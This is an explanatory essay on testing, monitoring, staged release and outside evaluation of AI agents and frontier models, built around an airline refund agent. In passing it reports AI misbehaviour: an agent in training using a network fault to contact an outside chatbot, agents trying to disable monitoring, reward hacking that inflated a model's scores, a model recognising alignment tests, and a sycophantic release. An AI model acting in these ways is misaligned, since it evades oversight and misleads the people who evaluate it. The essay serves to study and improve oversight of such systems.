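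Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a longer argument of this kind about misaligned models. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. It also lists the argument's limitations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that an earlier Anthropic report generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places.

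A well-organised argument can still be wrong, and safety cases for AI are at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an aspiration, and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. A safety case for the refund agent is much easier to make, since the agent has few tools and a low spending limit.

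OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that reviews one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work, then estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. The airline could also assess its agent's capabilities and safeguards separately, because a capable agent with strong limits and a weaker agent with loose ones may carry similar risks for different reasons.

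### Releasing in stages

Before the agent can pay refunds, the airline could first have it draft a decision on each request while staff continue to make the real one. Every disagreement would show a mistake by the agent, a mistake by the staff or an unclear policy. This resembles OpenAI's stage of internal use, except that the agent can't yet act, so its mistakes only waste staff time.

The airline could then give the agent 5% of conversations, which would include about 100 refund requests a week. If a fault made 20% of its decisions wrong, the agent would make about 20 wrong decisions in the first week, compared with 400 if the airline had released it to everyone. Staff who checked every payment would probably notice the fault within a day or two.

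A stage this small is much less useful for confirming a low rate. Collecting 1,500 refund requests, as many as in the test before release, would take 15 weeks at 5% of conversations and three weeks at 25%. A week without complaints at 5% is weak evidence, so the airline should expand after a set number of refund requests.

Staged release also depends on measuring the right thing. OpenAI's sycophantic update did well in a test on a small share of users because the company measured what users liked. Similarly, customers who receive too much money are likely to give the airline's agent excellent ratings, so the airline has to compare payments with its policy.

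After each stage, the airline should compare the results with its forecast. Suppose 5 of the 1,500 test cases went wrong (0.3%), but staff find 15 wrong decisions in the first 1,500 real requests (1%). That difference is unlikely to be chance. If most of the extra errors involve bookings made through travel agents, the test had too few such bookings, and the airline should add more and retest before expanding.

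After pausing its long-running model in 2026, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs to monitor its model and be able to pause it or roll it back.

### Monitoring and rollback

The best monitor for wrong refunds is probably ordinary code that checks every payment against the booking and the policy. Catching other failures requires reading the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. After each response, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

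On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These measurements are useful, but they rely on another AI's labels, so we don't know what share of all harmful conversations the method catches. Zhang and colleagues also say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. At the airline, a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 200 wrong flags a week. The airline would also need a different monitor for the agent's own mistakes, because this one detects harmful requests from users.

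The airline should also test its monitor before release. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents try to disable the monitoring. The airline could add 100 payments it knows are wrong to a copy of its records and count how many the monitor reports.

Detecting a problem is only useful if someone can stop it quickly. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI used a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the work. It has since built Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

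The airline gets about 12 refund requests an hour on average. An agent that paid $100 to everyone who asked would cost $3,000 in 2.5 hours, or about $400 if staff stopped it in 20 minutes. The limit per booking keeps these losses small. A fault that revealed private data would be a much stronger reason to stop the agent quickly.

A deployer could copy two features of Control Room. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, output from frontier models in research also stops. The airline can get much the same effect by having its payment service reject refunds from the agent when someone turns off a switch or the monitor stops responding. Telling the agent in its prompt to stop paying refunds would be less reliable, because the agent may be the part that has failed.

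To roll back a faulty agent, the airline needs to restore the previous model and prompt. Staff need a list of the payments and disclosures made since the fault began, so that they can correct what they can and inform the affected customers. The airline also needs enough people to take over the conversations. If it has dismissed most of its support staff, it may hesitate to switch the agent off.

### When to test again

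Developers' safety policies commonly specify when and how often to repeat evaluations, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsidering the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

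The airline needs similar triggers, including a new model version, an edited prompt, a new tool, a change in refund policy or a serious incident. For small edits, it can run a regression suite, a fixed set of tasks that the agent should nearly always pass. Anthropic recommends running such a suite continuously and moving tasks into it once the agent handles them reliably. Because even a short prompt edit can do real damage, the suite should cover every kind of failure in the airline's table.

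Some changes increase the risk without changing the agent's behaviour. If the airline raises its refund limit from $100 to $500, and the average wrong refund costs five times as much, the tolerable rate of wrong refunds falls from 1% to 0.2% for the same weekly loss. Testing for that rate while still allowing 8 failures would take 7,500 trials instead of 1,500.

Moving to a better model is also a reason to retest. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* cautions that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. For example, a more persistent agent might find a way to pay a refund where the previous one would have given up.

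### Can a small company afford this?

Rigorous evaluation slows releases even at large companies. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI believes its safety-case process delays releases but makes the company more confident in them. A company with ten employees may reasonably doubt that it has the resources for anything similar.

Running the tests would probably cost less than the staff time needed to build a realistic copy of the airline's booking system, write the cases and read the results. The airline's plan needs 7,600 runs, counting five tries for each planted attack. If each run cost 10 cents, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be $760.

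Published evidence about those costs is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures are a great start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. It also says that teams with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. It describes one company, Bolt AI, that built its evaluation system in three months, after its agent already had many users. None of this comes from a controlled study of costs, and Anthropic sells the models that these teams use. Even if an agent passed 50 tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, so a small set of tasks can reveal large faults but can't show that a serious one is rare.

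Small deployers often need fewer trials, however. If a company has V conversations a year and can tolerate T failures of some kind, its tolerable rate is T/V, and the number of clean trials it needs is about

3 ÷ (T/V) = 3V/T.

A company that has 10,000 conversations a year and can tolerate ten failures needs 3,000 trials. If it has a million conversations and can tolerate the same ten failures, it needs 300,000. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks, because one determined attacker can do as much damage to a small company as to a large one. It also doesn't make a very serious failure more acceptable to the customer who suffers it.

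A deployer can also reuse some of the developer's testing. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company tests each new model on topics such as child exploitation and self-harm, using clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. A small airline has little reason to repeat all of this. It can run a sample of such tests to check that its prompt and software haven't weakened the model's behaviour, then spend most of its effort on its own policies, tools and customer data, which the developer couldn't test. It should also find out which safeguards were active in the developer's tests.

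When testing is too expensive, a company can give the agent less authority. A small travel agency with 20 refund requests a day could let the agent draft each refund and have an employee approve it. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take ten minutes a day, and there would be few enough that the employee could concentrate on each one. The employee's corrections would also give the agency its first realistic test cases.

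## Who is responsible for the testing, and who checks it?

The airline can test its refund rules and the developer can test its model, but neither can evaluate the deployed system alone. The developer knows how it trained the model, what went wrong during training and how the model scored on general tests, but it has never seen the airline's refund policy. The airline knows its customers, booking data and the permissions it gave the agent, but it can't inspect the training, and it usually can't read the model's full reasoning or switch off the developer's filters.

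Some failures can only be predicted by combining what the model's developer and the airline know. Suppose a new model is more persistent than the last one, and the airline's payment service has a second route that skips the refund limit. The developer may know about the persistence, and the airline's engineers may know about the route. Unless one tells the other, nobody tests whether the new model finds the route.

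### How documents divide the work

Usage policies list what customers may not do with a model. Contracts often leave the customer responsible for checking that the model's output suits its purpose. Model documentation, such as system cards and deployer guides, describes what the developer tested and what it advises customers to add.

For agents, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers how well the model alone resists hidden instructions, and the company's guidance leaves the barriers around the model to the deployer. Neither document can show how many attacks get through the airline's finished barriers, so the airline has to measure that itself.

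A contract can also assign a duty to a company that can't carry it out. A ten-person travel agency has too few conversations to find a fault that appears once in 100,000, so it depends on the developer to disclose such faults and on its own staff to read the disclosure. For example, an API customer had to read Claude Fable 5's system card to learn that its product lacked the prompt fix Anthropic had made on claude.ai.

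### What the law requires before release

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they tested each model and tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must also run evaluations, including adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

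The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, come closer to the airline's evaluation plan. The provider must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and the deployer must assign human oversight and monitor the system in use. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. A refund agent is not high-risk under the Act, but the same model would be part of a high-risk system if the airline used it to choose between job applicants.

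American state laws on frontier models deal with much larger harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic under the law if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The airline's wrong refunds, at $1,200 a week, are far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

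NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law obliged a developer to let outsiders run tests, and that the EU Act only recommends outside evaluators for large developers. Illinois's SB 315 appears to be an exception because it provides for independent audits, and California also passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. Even a thorough audit of a developer would not show whether the airline's own agent applies the refund policy.

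The duties to test before release therefore don't cover many of the most common failures. In ordinary commercial use, neither the EU rules nor SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone to measure how often an assistant flatters its users, a filter blocks a chemist's legitimate question, a routing fault gives some customers worse answers, or a support agent pays the wrong refund.

General law can still apply after harm occurs. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The ruling gives deployers a reason to test, but few customers will sue over such a small sum. Governments can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports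 that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, describing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### What an outside test can establish

Because the law leaves so much out, most outside testing of frontier models has been voluntary. OpenAI, for example, has agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it uses outside testers to confirm safety claims, guard against blind spots and increase transparency.

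Testers can get very different scores from the same model, so OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks them to state which of three claims their test supports: that a model can do something when the set-up brings out its best performance, that a safeguard withstands a certain kind of attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. Evidence for the first claim depends heavily on how much computing the model can use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Testers should report the score from such a test as a lower bound.

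Under the playbook, testers should also read samples of the model's work for signs that the score is misleading. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes that came from reward hacking. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But Apollo saw clear signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples, which makes the result less reassuring.

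The most useful recommendation for deployers is that a report state the exact model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, so that the airline can see how the tested system differs from its own. The playbook mostly covers capabilities and safeguards, and a footnote leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. Six months later, misalignment became the main subject of OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors.

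### From pledges to pilots

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, in a hurry, shortly before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' skills in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra but got four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

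More time for testing at the end of development would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo proposes embedding evaluators in the company with the same access as employees.

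In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles OpenAI published on 22 September. Under these principles, developers get time to fix problems before assessors publish, and can ask for redactions. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists four areas for assessment: safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment incidents.

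A week later, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under it.

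OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and said they also supported its commitments under the Accord. The agreements' terms vary considerably.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; training data, code, logs and intermediate models | Only agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI can redact evidence |
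| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate models, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities | One training run; scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, not settled |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their full reasoning | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
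| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Researchers embedded with Goodfire's own analysis tools | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

All four study the developer's models and tests, mostly during training and internal use, so none of them will examine a customer's product. Transluce's work comes closest, because if OpenAI's tests for deception turn out to be poor, every deployer that relies on the published results has a reason to do more testing of its own.

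### Is this the access that OpenAI promised?

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach.

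OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says they are getting "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for judging the key safety claims.

The critics are right about the promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

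The pilots are nonetheless much larger than what came before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach and that their visits to OpenAI totaled six days, which is at most 18 person-days. Apollo's six staff could put in about 500 person-days over four months if they all work full time.

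thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap seems more serious than the lack of Slack. An assessor who studied only the tests could have missed OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic update of April 2025 despite its expert testers' unease. Transluce and OpenAI intend a second assessment in early 2027, which would also look at how test results inform decisions to release a model, though they have not settled the details.

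### Secrecy

OpenAI has good reasons to keep some information private. A report that explained how to get past a safeguard would help attackers, and training methods are trade secrets. Under the agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed not to hide data simply because they were unfavourable. But a reader who sees a redacted passage can't tell which reason applied.

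The assessors have responded to this by insisting on the right to describe the limits of their own work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report.

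This resembles the recommendations in *What information should AI evaluators share?* by ISED, a Canadian government department. The paper distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. The public should learn an evaluation's purpose, method, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, while details that could help an attacker go only to those who need them. A board committee is a weaker choice of trusted body than a government institute, because the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

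Two of the restrictions are harder to defend. First, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use. Second, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That protects readers from rumours, but an employee who has seen something wrong may not want the company asked to confirm it. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired the three researchers for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, which could make their former colleagues more cautious.

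Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train a model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect that guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

### Can an evaluator be independent of the company it evaluates?

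Developers decide who gets access to unreleased models, so an evaluator that offends a developer may lose the access it needs to do its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

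Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what assessors examine and sets different terms for each of them. For example, OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff, though for stated reasons such as security and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and keeps editorial control of its report, apart from the restrictions described above. Goodfire's position looks more like a contractor's, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's use. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but was turned down.

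Anthropic's embedded evaluators come from the consulting firm Accenture and are to have the employee-like access that OpenAI's assessors lack. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. An evaluator with wide access may find more faults than one with narrow access, yet report fewer if it has a commercial reason to be lenient. Until both programmes publish their findings, it is hard to say which arrangement is better. Anthropic also submits some of its risk reports to METR for review, which makes it less dependent on Accenture's judgement.

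Even with full access and complete independence, testers would still need reliable methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that each step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds variation to the results. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

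A developer could cite these weaknesses as grounds for starting with small pilots and setting standards later. An evaluator could argue that because tests are unreliable, outsiders need access to code, training records and staff, so that their conclusions don't depend on a single score. The second argument seems stronger for severe risks, because pilots are the quickest way to learn which kinds of access reveal faults. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access achieves little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

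The airline will probably have no embedded assessors, but it can apply the same principle cheaply. The team that built the refund agent should not choose or grade the test cases used for the release decision. Someone from the fraud or complaints department could do both, with access to the agent's logs and authority to report directly to whoever approves the release.
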